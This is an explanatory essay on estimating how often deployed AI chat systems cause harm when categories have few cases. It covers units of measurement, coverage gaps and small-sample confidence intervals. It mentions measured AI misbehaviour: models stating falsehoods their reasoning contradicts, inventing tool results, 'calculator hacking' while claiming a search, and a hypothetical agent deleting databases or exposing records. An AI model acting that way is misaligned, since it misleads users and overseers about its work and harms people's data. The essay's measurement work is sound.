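# Estimating how often deployed AI causes harm when most categories have few observed cases

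## Reported rates of harm in deployed AI and the problem of sparse categories

Companies that offer AI chat systems to the public have begun to publish estimates of how often harm appears in their use, such as the share of users who talk about suicide or the share of the system's replies that praise an extremist movement. Each estimate is a prevalence, the share of units in a defined population that fall into a harm category. A unit can be a user, a whole conversation or a turn (one reply by the AI system).

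Harmful units are rare, and developers sort them into many categories, so even a large sample may contain at most one or two cases in a given category, too few for a reliable rate. National statistics offices face the same problem when they estimate unemployment in every county from a survey that reached only a dozen people in some counties, and survey statisticians have spent decades developing methods for it. Whether those methods could help with AI traffic depends on how developers get their figures.

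### How a developer gets a figure

The system's operator logs its traffic and draws a sample of turns. A grader, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, reads each sampled turn and labels it as violating a written policy or not. If *y* of *n* sampled turns are violations in a given category, the estimated rate for that category is *y*/*n*. Statisticians call this the direct estimate because it uses only that category's own cases.

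Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe one such pipeline in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled ChatGPT turns uniformly, so every eligible turn had the same chance of selection. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, then graded the last reply in each sampled conversation, using a fixed prompt for each of 20 categories. Category definitions can be short. Extremism, for example, covers praise for extremist causes as well as propaganda, recruitment and practical help. The prompts have to stay fixed because a developer who rewrites them between two measurements can no longer tell a change in the model from a change in the grading.

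Automated grading is hard to avoid at this scale. Grading 700,000 conversations against twenty categories requires 14 million separate judgements. Human reviewers can check the automated grader on a small subset, but the published rate is based on the grader's labels.

### What developers have published

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The corresponding shares of messages were much lower, at 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03% respectively.

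These percentages represent large numbers of people because ChatGPT has so many users. The Australian Psychological Society put the first two at 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. That user base had passed 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). With this many users, a small error in a percentage also becomes a large error in the number of people. If the true share for psychosis and mania were 0.05% instead of 0.07%, the first estimate would be too high by 160,000 people.

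OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods developed and as users changed their behaviour. It also warned that because the events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably. It gave no sample size or margin of error for the prevalence figures, though it gave sample sizes for the expert reviews in the same post.

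In January 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published rates of "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). The term means the risk that an exchange leads a user towards distorted beliefs, value judgements that are not really the user's own, or actions that go against the user's values. According to Anthropic, a filter first removed purely technical exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and the researchers validated the ratings against human labels. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000.

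Even the rarest of these rates corresponds to about 250 of the 1.5 million conversations, so its sampling error is small. The labels are a larger source of doubt because the raters were automated, the phenomena are subjective, and a potential for harm is not a confirmed harm. An outside auditor who could label only 20,000 of the same conversations would expect to find about three of the rarest kind, so the sampling error would be large.

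### Why banned accounts do not measure prevalence

Developers also publish counts of enforcement actions, which readers can easily mistake for measures of how much harm there is. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and, in its July update, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

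That last step is nearly an eightfold rise in six months, but it does not establish that misuse rose eightfold. Anthropic bans an account only when it detects a violation, so a better classifier or a campaign against fake accounts raises the number of bans even if users behave exactly as before. Anthropic also does not compare the number of bans with the number of accounts or the volume of traffic, so the figure is not a rate. An account with a single violation adds as much to the count as an account with thousands.

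Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban have also widened. For the first half of 2025 it named only violations of its Usage Policy, but for the two later periods it also named its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The 11.4 million could therefore include people who did nothing harmful but were in a country Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason.

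Some bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of the 52,000 appeals, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11% of the 398,000 appeals. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans, because only a small minority of banned users appealed, and they probably differ from those who did not.

Anthropic treats enforcement and measurement as separate work. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the classifiers that steer replies or lead to account bans separately from the monitoring meant "to understand the prevalence of particular harms". Published case studies can't replace that monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse", because the company picked the most notable and novel ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026)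 reports a proportion from the company's stock-market filing, which estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is a share of revenue, however, and a few heavy spenders could account for much of it.

### OpenAI's rates for twenty categories

The main public data on rates by category are measurements that Williams and colleagues made after models were released. They used these to check their forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave, which they made by having the model answer real conversations from an earlier model's deployment. The measurements cover about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of those come from GPT-5.4, from 12 to 26 March 2026.

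Nine of the 20 categories concern misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The other eleven concern harmful content and harmful ways of treating the user. For GPT-5.4, the lowest rate is 2.2 per 100,000 turns, for reasoning that mentions that the model is being evaluated. The highest is 322.3 per 100,000, for stating as fact something that the model's own reasoning indicates is untrue. All of these rates come from graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, and the researchers say that the procedures "may be imperfect". The rates also cover only a filtered subset of ChatGPT traffic.

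The table lists the eleven content categories and the average number of cases each would have in samples of two sizes if the published rates were exactly right.

| Category | Rate per 100,000 turns | Average cases in 20,000 turns | Average cases in 700,000 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 22.0 | 771 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 12.7 | 444 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 7.8 | 273 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 6.4 | 225 |
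| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 3.2 | 111 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 2.7 | 96 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 2.5 | 86 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 2.3 | 80 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 1.0 | 36 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.9 | 32 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 0.7 | 26 |

With 700,000 turns, each of the eleven categories has at least a couple of dozen cases. With 20,000 turns, seven of them have fewer than four cases. Those seven include self-harm, extremism and sexual content involving minors, where a wrong figure could do a lot of damage.

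### What one expected case means

If a category has a true rate of 5 per 100,000 turns, a sample of 20,000 turns will contain 20,000 × 0.00005 = 1 case on average. Even an auditor who makes no mistakes has about a 37% chance of finding no cases and reporting a rate of 0, and about a 37% chance of finding one and reporting 5 per 100,000. There is about an 18% chance of finding two cases and reporting 10 per 100,000, and about an 8% chance of finding three or more and reporting at least 15.

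The gap between the sample's rate and the true rate that comes from this luck of the draw is sampling error. Its typical size follows from the variance of the estimate, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own long-run average over many repeated samples. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and for a simple random sample it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

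where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of turns. With *p* at 5 per 100,000 and *n* at 20,000, the standard error is also 5 per 100,000, as large as the rate itself. For sexual content, at 110.2, it is about 23, or a fifth of the rate. To get the rarer category down to a fifth as well, the auditor would need 25 expected cases, and so 500,000 labelled turns.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible samples. A grader that flags innocent jokes as harassment causes bias, as does a sample that leaves out part of the traffic. More data reduces the variance but not the bias.

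A 95% interval is a range around an estimate that expresses its uncertainty. The method used to calculate it would capture the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, if its assumptions hold. For one case in 20,000 turns, a standard method gives a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 28 cases per 100,000 turns. The true rate could therefore be nearly as high as the rate for emotional reliance in the table, or close to zero.

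Comparisons over time are less reliable than single estimates because both figures are uncertain. Williams and colleagues measured extremism at 0.8 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4, more than a fivefold rise. If those were the true rates, an auditor with 20,000 turns from each model would find an average of 0.2 cases for GPT-5.2 and 0.9 for GPT-5.4. About one time in three, the auditor would find no cases in either sample and so would see no sign of the rise.

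Even very large samples are too small to measure the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, the company relies on adversarial testing and other targeted work.

### Trading a little bias for less variance

The direct estimate has no sampling bias when the sample is random, but for a rare category its variance is very large relative to the rate. Most remedies accept some bias to reduce the variance. Suppose the auditor, before seeing any data, guesses that a typical category runs at 10 per 100,000, and reports the midpoint between that guess and the direct estimate. For the category whose true rate is 5, the midpoint is too high by 2.5 on average, but its standard error falls from 5 to 2.5. Total error, usually measured as the square root of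 the squared bias plus the variance, falls from 5 to about 3.5. For sexual content, the same method gives an estimate about 50 too low on average, and total error rises from about 23 to about 51. How far the estimate is moved should therefore depend on how much data the category has, and the value it is moved towards should come from evidence rather than a guess.

Several methods from survey statistics can help estimate harm rates in categories with few cases. Partial pooling estimates the rates for all categories together and pulls each one towards a common value, with a stronger pull for categories with less data. A regression can replace the common value with a prediction based on known features of the category, such as its rate under the previous model. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) applies the same idea to combinations of product, language and type of use, then averages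 the results, weighting each combination by its known share of traffic. Auditors can also improve the data by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, or by using a set of human labels to correct for the grader's mistakes.

These methods deal with a shortage of cases and with some known distortions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the wider difficulties of monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in the spring of 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report collects what practitioners find hard and measures nothing, but some of the complaints bear directly on published rates. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring and found none. One said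 that recording the uncertainty of results is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Reading user logs can intrude on privacy, companies share little of what they learn, and human review struggles to keep pace with systems that grow quickly.

Participants also said it is often unclear what exactly to monitor, and that choice can greatly affect the reported rate. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000, contained possible signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Its researchers' 2026 rate for self-harm, which counts replies in which the model gave unsafe help, is 3.7 per 100,000.

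## What a prevalence figure measures

The two self-harm figures, 50 and 3.7 per 100,000, can both be correct because they are ratios of different things. If the label *Y*ⱼ is 1 for a unit *j* that meets the category's definition and 0 for any other, then over *N* units

prevalence = Σ *Y*ⱼ / *N*.

The publisher has to decide what counts as a unit, which units are labeled 1, whose traffic the population includes, which dates it covers and which version of the policy applies. Changing any of these decisions can change the figure even if users and the model behave as before.

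### Messages, conversations and users

In OpenAI's figures for psychosis or mania, 0.07% of weekly users against 0.01% of messages, the share of users is higher because a user who shows such signs in a few messages counts in full, while all of that user's ordinary messages go into the denominator of the message rate. If both figures come from the same labels, they are related by

share of messages = share of users × *k*/*M*,

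where *M* is the average number of messages per active user in a week and *k* is the average number of flagged messages per flagged user. The published pair makes *k* about a seventh of *M*. If the average user had 70 messages a week (a number invented for the arithmetic), the average flagged user would have about 10 flagged ones. Rounding matters a lot here, since 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, and *k* could then be anywhere from about 5 to 16.

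The same division does not work for the suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, because they differ in definition as well as unit. Only the message figure includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so nobody can work out from these figures how concentrated the messages are among users.

Measuring prevalence per conversation is a compromise between measuring it per message and per user, but the boundaries of a conversation are partly arbitrary. Some people start a new chat for every question, and others keep one chat going for months. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) splits long chat histories wherever the wording of consecutive prompts suggests a new topic. This divided more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 users into about 395,000 "subchats". A different splitting rule would produce a different number of conversations, and so a different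 rate for the same messages.

Rates per conversation also tend to exceed rates per turn, since a conversation with ten replies has ten chances to contain a bad one. Anthropic's rate of 1 in 6,000 conversations for distorted actions is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's rates per turn. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations but graded only the last reply in each. Earlier violations did not count, so their results are not rates per conversation.

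### What users attempt and what the model does

For harms that begin with a user's request, the rate of violating replies is a product:

rate of violating replies = rate of risky requests × share of those requests that the model handles badly.

Suppose 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking and the model answers 10% of them badly. The rate of bad replies is then 5 per 100,000. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and updated model cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, which in this example would bring 5 down to 1.75. The 50 would not move at all, because the update changed the model and not its users. (The 10% is invented. OpenAI published the size of the reduction without the level it started from.)

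Estimating how many people are in distress requires the first factor, while judging whether the model is safe requires the second. The product alone doesn't show whether a drop came from the model improving or from people with risky requests going elsewhere. The formula also doesn't fit some harms, such as a model deceiving a user who asked for nothing improper.

### Weighting by exposure

Social media platforms face a version of the unit problem, because one post can have a million viewers and another none. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest handles it. Their measure is the share of a day's views that went to violating content:

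θ = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ,

where *C*ⱼ is the number of views that item *j* received that day and *Y*ⱼ is its label. Take a platform with 10,000 items and a million views in a day, on which ten items violate the policy. By item, the prevalence is 0.1%. If those ten items had 20 views between them, the exposure-weighted prevalence is 0.002%, and if one of them spread widely and brought the total to 50,000 views, it is 5%.

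A chatbot's reply normally has one reader, the person who asked for it, so every *C*ⱼ is 1 and the formula reduces to the unweighted share of turns. But exceptions are becoming more important. A user can post a reply publicly, a business can send one generated text to thousands of customers, and an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions) can produce hundreds of intermediate steps that nobody reads. In principle, *C*ⱼ should be the number of people each output reached, but developers seldom know what happens to a text after it leaves their system. They can instead weight by reply length or reading time, but that measures a different kind of exposure.

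Dobi and colleagues also define user reach, the fraction of a day's active users who saw at least one violating item. They leave its full treatment to future work because it requires adding up each user's views. For a chatbot, the counterpart is the share of users who received at least one violating reply. OpenAI's 0.07% is similar in form, but it is based on signs in what users wrote rather than on the replies they received.

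### Whose traffic, when, and under which policy

OpenAI's rates per category cover only some ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on OpenAI's models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, and considered only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.

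These exclusions could push the rates either way. People may prefer temporary chats for things they would rather not keep a record of, while business accounts probably produce less sexual content than personal ones. If a fraction *w* of all traffic is in the measured population, then

overall rate = *w* × measured rate + (1 − *w*) × rate in the rest.

With *w* at 60% (again invented) and the published self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, the overall rate would be 2.2 if the unmeasured traffic had no cases and 6.2 if it had a rate of 10. A larger sample of the measured traffic would not narrow that range. Developers can correct for some gaps in coverage by reweighting, but only where they have some data from each kind of traffic.

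Filters in research datasets can be worse for this purpose, because many of them remove the conversations a harm estimate needs to count. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, from which Anthropic had first removed the fewer than 5% that broke its usage policies. That filter suits a study of how people collaborate with AI, but a harm rate computed from the remaining conversations would mostly measure what the filter missed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and leaves out immediate refusals and conversations with tags such as "adversarial" or "explicit". Excluding the tagged conversations removes likely violations from the numerator, and excluding the refusals shrinks the denominator.

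Outsiders have few sources independent of the companies' own reports. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes one, the AI Observatory, a public project by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. It pools conversations that users consented to share from seven existing datasets, with 85,633 turns (each a prompt with its reply) from 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025. At OpenAI's self-harm rate, that many turns would contain about three cases across all 52 models. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from those who do not, especially on sensitive subjects.

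A prevalence figure also depends on when it was measured. Williams and colleagues found that for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although in the categories with the largest changes, rates varied more between models. They caution that OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) during those periods. A developer who compares one week of an old model with one week of a new one could easily mistake ordinary variation over time for an effect of the new model.

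For rates per user, the length of the period matters even if the weekly rate is constant. Suppose 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania every week, and the user base stays the same. Over four weeks, the share of users could range from 0.07%, if the same people show signs each week, to 0.28%, if different people do. The share of messages would still be 0.01%.

Policies change too. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues label each item under the policy in force on the day. They track policy and prompt versions, and periodically relabel older content so the series stays comparable. An AI developer could do the same with stored conversations, if it is allowed to keep them that long.

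### Categories are choices

People decide which behaviours a harm category covers, and developers decide differently. The three largest categories in *sharetrawl*, a dataset on the sharing platform Hugging Face, are misinformation, deception and defamation, none of which is among OpenAI's eleven content categories. New categories also appear, and a behaviour can have no published rate until someone has noticed and named it. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's researchers found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They measured it at 35.2 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, a higher rate than for most of the content categories.

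Categories overlap, so adding their rates does not give the overall rate. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a dataset of one million conversations with 25 models, has 54,427 conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message. The counts for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm sum to 69,088, which is 27% higher, because many conversations fall into several categories. OpenAI's eleven content rates sum to 311.5 per 100,000 turns, which would be the overall rate only if no turn had more than one type of violation. The overall rate could be as low as 110.2, the rate for sexual content, if all the other violations occurred in turns that also had sexual content. Readers cannot know the exact figure unless the developer publishes it.

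Splitting a category leaves fewer expected cases in each part even when the total amount of harm is unchanged, so a report may show many zeros only because it has many categories. Emotional reliance, at 32.1 per 100,000 turns, has 6.4 expected cases in a sample of 20,000 turns. If a developer divides it into five equal subcategories, each has about 1.3. The standard error rises from 39% of the rate for the whole category to 88% for each subcategory. The chance of finding no cases rises from about 0.2% to 28%, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of the five subcategories has no cases.

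Merging categories can hide changes in rare harms, because the common ones dominate the total. Sexual content involving minors occurs at a rate of 12.3 per 100,000 turns, and other sexual content at 110.2. If a developer merged the two categories and they did not overlap, the combined rate would be 122.5. If the rate for content involving minors, which is far more serious, then doubled, the combined rate would rise by only 10%. In a sample of 20,000 turns, that is 2 or 3 extra cases on top of about 25, too few to notice when chance alone typically moves the count by 5. A developer could instead publish a sum weighted by severity, but the result would then depend on a judgement about how many insults are as bad as one set of instructions for self-harm.

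Reporting two categories separately makes sense when they differ greatly in severity, when the law treats them differently, or when the developer would respond differently to a rise in each. Otherwise, splitting them makes the estimates less precise and has little benefit. Having few cases is a poor reason to merge categories, since some of the gravest harms are also the rarest. When cases are few, it is better to publish a figure for the broad category alongside figures for its parts, and to fix the list of categories before anyone looks at the counts. A developer who chooses the categories after seeing the counts can hide a bad result by merging it into a larger category or splitting it into several unremarkable ones.

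### Three hard cases

Suppose a service's 20,000 users have 200,000 conversations in a week and receive a million replies. One user gets 400 violating replies and nobody else gets any.

| Unit | Calculation | Rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn | 400 / 1,000,000 | 40 |
| User in that week | 1 / 20,000 | 5 |
| Conversation, if one contains all 400 replies | 1 / 200,000 | 0.5 |
| Conversation, if each reply has its own | 400 / 200,000 | 200 |

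All four rates are correct, and the highest is 400 times the lowest. The rate per turn is the right one for how often the model produces such replies, and the rate per user for how many people it affects. A report that gives both lets readers see that a single account is responsible. (Repeated turns from one user are also weaker evidence than the same number from many users.)

Real data can be nearly this lopsided. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examines 145 transcripts donated by users of two companion chatbots, 47 from Replika and 98 from Character.AI. The Replika transcripts average 564 turns because a few are very long, while the Character.AI transcripts average 64. Replika therefore accounts for a third of the transcripts but about four-fifths of the turns, so a pooled rate per turn would mostly describe Replika.

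The numerator depends on how the policy is worded. Over weeks of drafting a novel with violent or sexual scenes, a writer may ask for hundreds of passages that come close to the policy's limit, and a small change in wording can move all of them across it. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that items the grader wrongly flagged were rarely harmless and tended to be borderline. They still count these as errors because the metric has to follow the written policy. Experts do not always agree on where the line is. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing clear and borderline cases separately. If there are 10 clear cases and 30 borderline ones per 100,000, readers can see that the headline figure could be 10 or 40 depending on where the line falls.

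The turn is harder to use as a unit for agents. A typical agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as editing a file or sending a network request, according to Williams and colleagues. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks of 300 steps each, and in three of them it takes one destructive step, such as deleting a database. That is 1 per 100,000 steps but 300 per 100,000 tasks. A database's owner cares about the rate per task. The rate per step can also fall by accident, because a new model that takes twice as many steps on the same tasks, and does the same damage in three of them, has half the rate. Some tasks cause harm even though no single step is a violation. An agent might copy customer records into a folder at step 20 and make that folder public at step 200, with a good reason each time. A grader that reads one step at a time could pass both, so for harms of this kind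 the unit has to be the whole task.

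## What a handful of cases can say about one category

Even if an auditor fixes the unit, the population and the categories, and labels every sampled turn correctly, the estimates will still have sampling error. The table shows how this error can affect results for the eleven content categories in one sample of 20,000 turns. The true rates are the ones Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, treated here as exact. The counts are invented, but each could easily occur by chance given the rate beside it. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

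| Category | True rate | Cases in 20,000 turns (invented) | Direct estimate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 27 | 135 | 89 to 196 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 9 | 45 | 21 to 85 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5 | 25 | 8 to 58 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 8 | 40 | 17 to 79 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 3 | 15 | 3 to 44 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 5 | 25 | 8 to 58 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 3 | 15 | 3 to 44 |
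| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 18 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 18 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 2 | 10 | 1 to 36 |

Each case adds 5 per 100,000 to an estimate, so one case more or less greatly changes the estimates at the bottom of the table. Self-harm is the rarest category, but its estimate is nearly three times its true rate. That estimate is also twice the one for non-violent wrongdoing, whose true rate is three times as high as self-harm's. The two zeros are not unusual, since with these true rates about 85% of samples of this size would have no cases in at least one of the eleven categories.

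The intervals use the "exact" method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For two cases, the upper limit is 36 per 100,000, the rate at which a sample would contain two or fewer cases only 2.5% of the time. The auditor would expect about seven cases at that rate. The lower limit is about 1.2 per 100,000, the rate at which a sample would contain two or more cases only 2.5% of the time. All eleven intervals contain the true rate, but the one for self-harm is so wide that its upper limit is about thirty times its lower limit.

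### Why the textbook interval fails

Introductory courses teach a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the estimate itself. It assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. For *y* cases of something rare in *n* turns, the limits are close to

(*y* ± 1.96√*y*)/*n*.

With 27 cases, this method gives an interval of 84 to 186 per 100,000, which is close to the exact interval. With one, two or three cases, the lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate. With no cases, the interval runs from 0 to 0, so the auditor would be reporting certainty that the model never praises extremists.

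The method's failure when a sample contains no cases sharply lowers its coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true value. At the true self-harm rate, 48% of samples of 20,000 turns contain no cases, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 52% of the time.

Coverage doesn't improve steadily as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed it for a true rate of 0.5% at many sample sizes. It climbs to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The interval for a single observed case ends at about 2.96 cases, and the expected number of cases passes that point at 592 items. From then on, the interval misses the true rate whenever a sample has exactly one case, as about 15% of samples do. The same drop occurs between two categories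 in the table. Coverage is about 93% for violence (2.7 expected cases) but only about 82% for violent wrongdoing (3.2 expected cases), although violent wrongdoing is more common.

Many textbooks warn that this interval should be used only when the expected number of cases is at least 5 or 10. The auditor can't check this condition because it depends on the unknown true rate. The condition is also too lenient. Brown and colleagues show that in large samples, coverage can still fall to 87.5% with at least five expected cases and to 92.6% with at least ten. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has a stricter rule. For death rates based on fewer than 100 deaths, *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* (Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues) replaces the bell curve with exact limits for rare events. Every category in the table has far fewer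 than 100 cases.

### Zero cases and the rule of three

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent turns contain no cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If cases occur at rate *p*, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is about e^(−*np*), which is 5% when *np* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So if the sample has no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, since any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

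For mental health and extremism, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 per 100,000. The table has 18 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, which raises the 3 in the rule to 3.7. Both limits are roughly three to four times the corresponding true rates, so finding no cases is compatible with any rate from zero to one higher than that for sexual content involving minors.

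The same arithmetic helps in choosing a sample size. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that large. With 20,000 turns, the rate has to be 15 per 100,000 for the same chance, and six of the eleven categories are rarer than that.

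In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. For AI traffic, the first question is how many violations the grader misses. If it misses half, zero flagged cases in 20,000 turns allow a true rate of up to 30 per 100,000. The rule of three also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out in a review of drug safety, but *n* is then the size of the subgroup. If 2,000 of the sampled turns are in Spanish and none is a case of extremism, the upper limit on the rate of extremism in Spanish turns is 150 per 100,000.

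An upper limit is also a poor estimate. The same review describes a regulatory practice of using 3/*n* as the frequency of side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and warns that this can make them look more common than they are. An auditor would make the same mistake by listing extremism at 15 and non-violent wrongdoing at 5, even though only non-violent wrongdoing had a case.

The sum of several upper limits is more pessimistic than the stated 5%, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. The limits for mental health and extremism add up to 30 per 100,000. But the 20,000 turns contained no case of either, so applying the rule to the two categories together gives 15 per 100,000. If both true rates were 15 per 100,000, the chance of finding no case of either would be 0.25%.

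### Exact, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

Statisticians have several replacements for the textbook interval, and Brown and colleagues compare the main ones. The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate. A candidate *p* belongs to the interval if the direct estimate is within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of it. For rare events the limits are close to

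(*y* + 1.92 ± 1.96√(*y* + 0.96))/*n*,

which leaves a sensible width even when *y* is zero.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the data came in, and updates it with the sample to get a posterior distribution. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a case and half a harmless turn to the sample. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, except that the lower limit is 0 when there are no cases.

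| Method | 0 cases | 2 cases | 27 cases | Coverage at the true self-harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook | 0 to 0 | −4 to 24 | 84 to 186 | 52% |
| Exact | 0 to 18 | 1.2 to 36 | 89 to 196 | 99% |
| Wilson | 0 to 19 | 2.7 to 36 | 93 to 196 | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 13 | 2.1 to 32 | 91 to 193 | 96% |

The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and prefer Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40, and a close relative of Wilson's interval for larger ones. But they average performance over all possible rates from 0 to 1, and harm rates are very close to 0, where Wilson and Jeffreys can both perform poorly. If the true rate is 0.8 per 100,000, the published extremism rate for GPT-5.2, a single case in 20,000 turns gives a Wilson interval that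 starts just above that rate, and coverage falls to about 85%. The Jeffreys upper limit for zero cases is too low, and Brown and colleagues suggest replacing it with the exact one. For a safety report, I expect the guarantee to justify the extra width, because an interval that is too narrow can lead readers to miss a serious problem.

Recent advice on AI evaluation is similar. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models and found that textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for a single pass rate, and advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. The bootstrap estimates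 uncertainty by resampling the observed data, so if 20,000 turns contain no cases, every resample will also contain none.

For rare harms, the number of cases matters much more than the number of turns. The textbook interval still fails at 20,000 turns, far above the "few hundred" threshold, so an auditor could misapply that threshold. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1, so few were close to zero.

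When a category has no observed cases, its Bayesian interval depends heavily on the prior. With no cases in 20,000 turns, the Jeffreys prior gives an average rate of 2.5 per 100,000, while a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, gives 5. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys version, (*y* + ½)/(*n* + 1), to keep ratios finite when a category has no cases. If a category went from zero cases to two in samples of equal size, that formula would show a fivefold rise, and the uniform prior a threefold one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should instead use a prior that reflects what they know. In partial pooling, that knowledge comes from the other categories.

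### How many cases an estimate needs

Dividing the standard error by the rate gives the relative error:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *p* ≈ 1/√(*np*).

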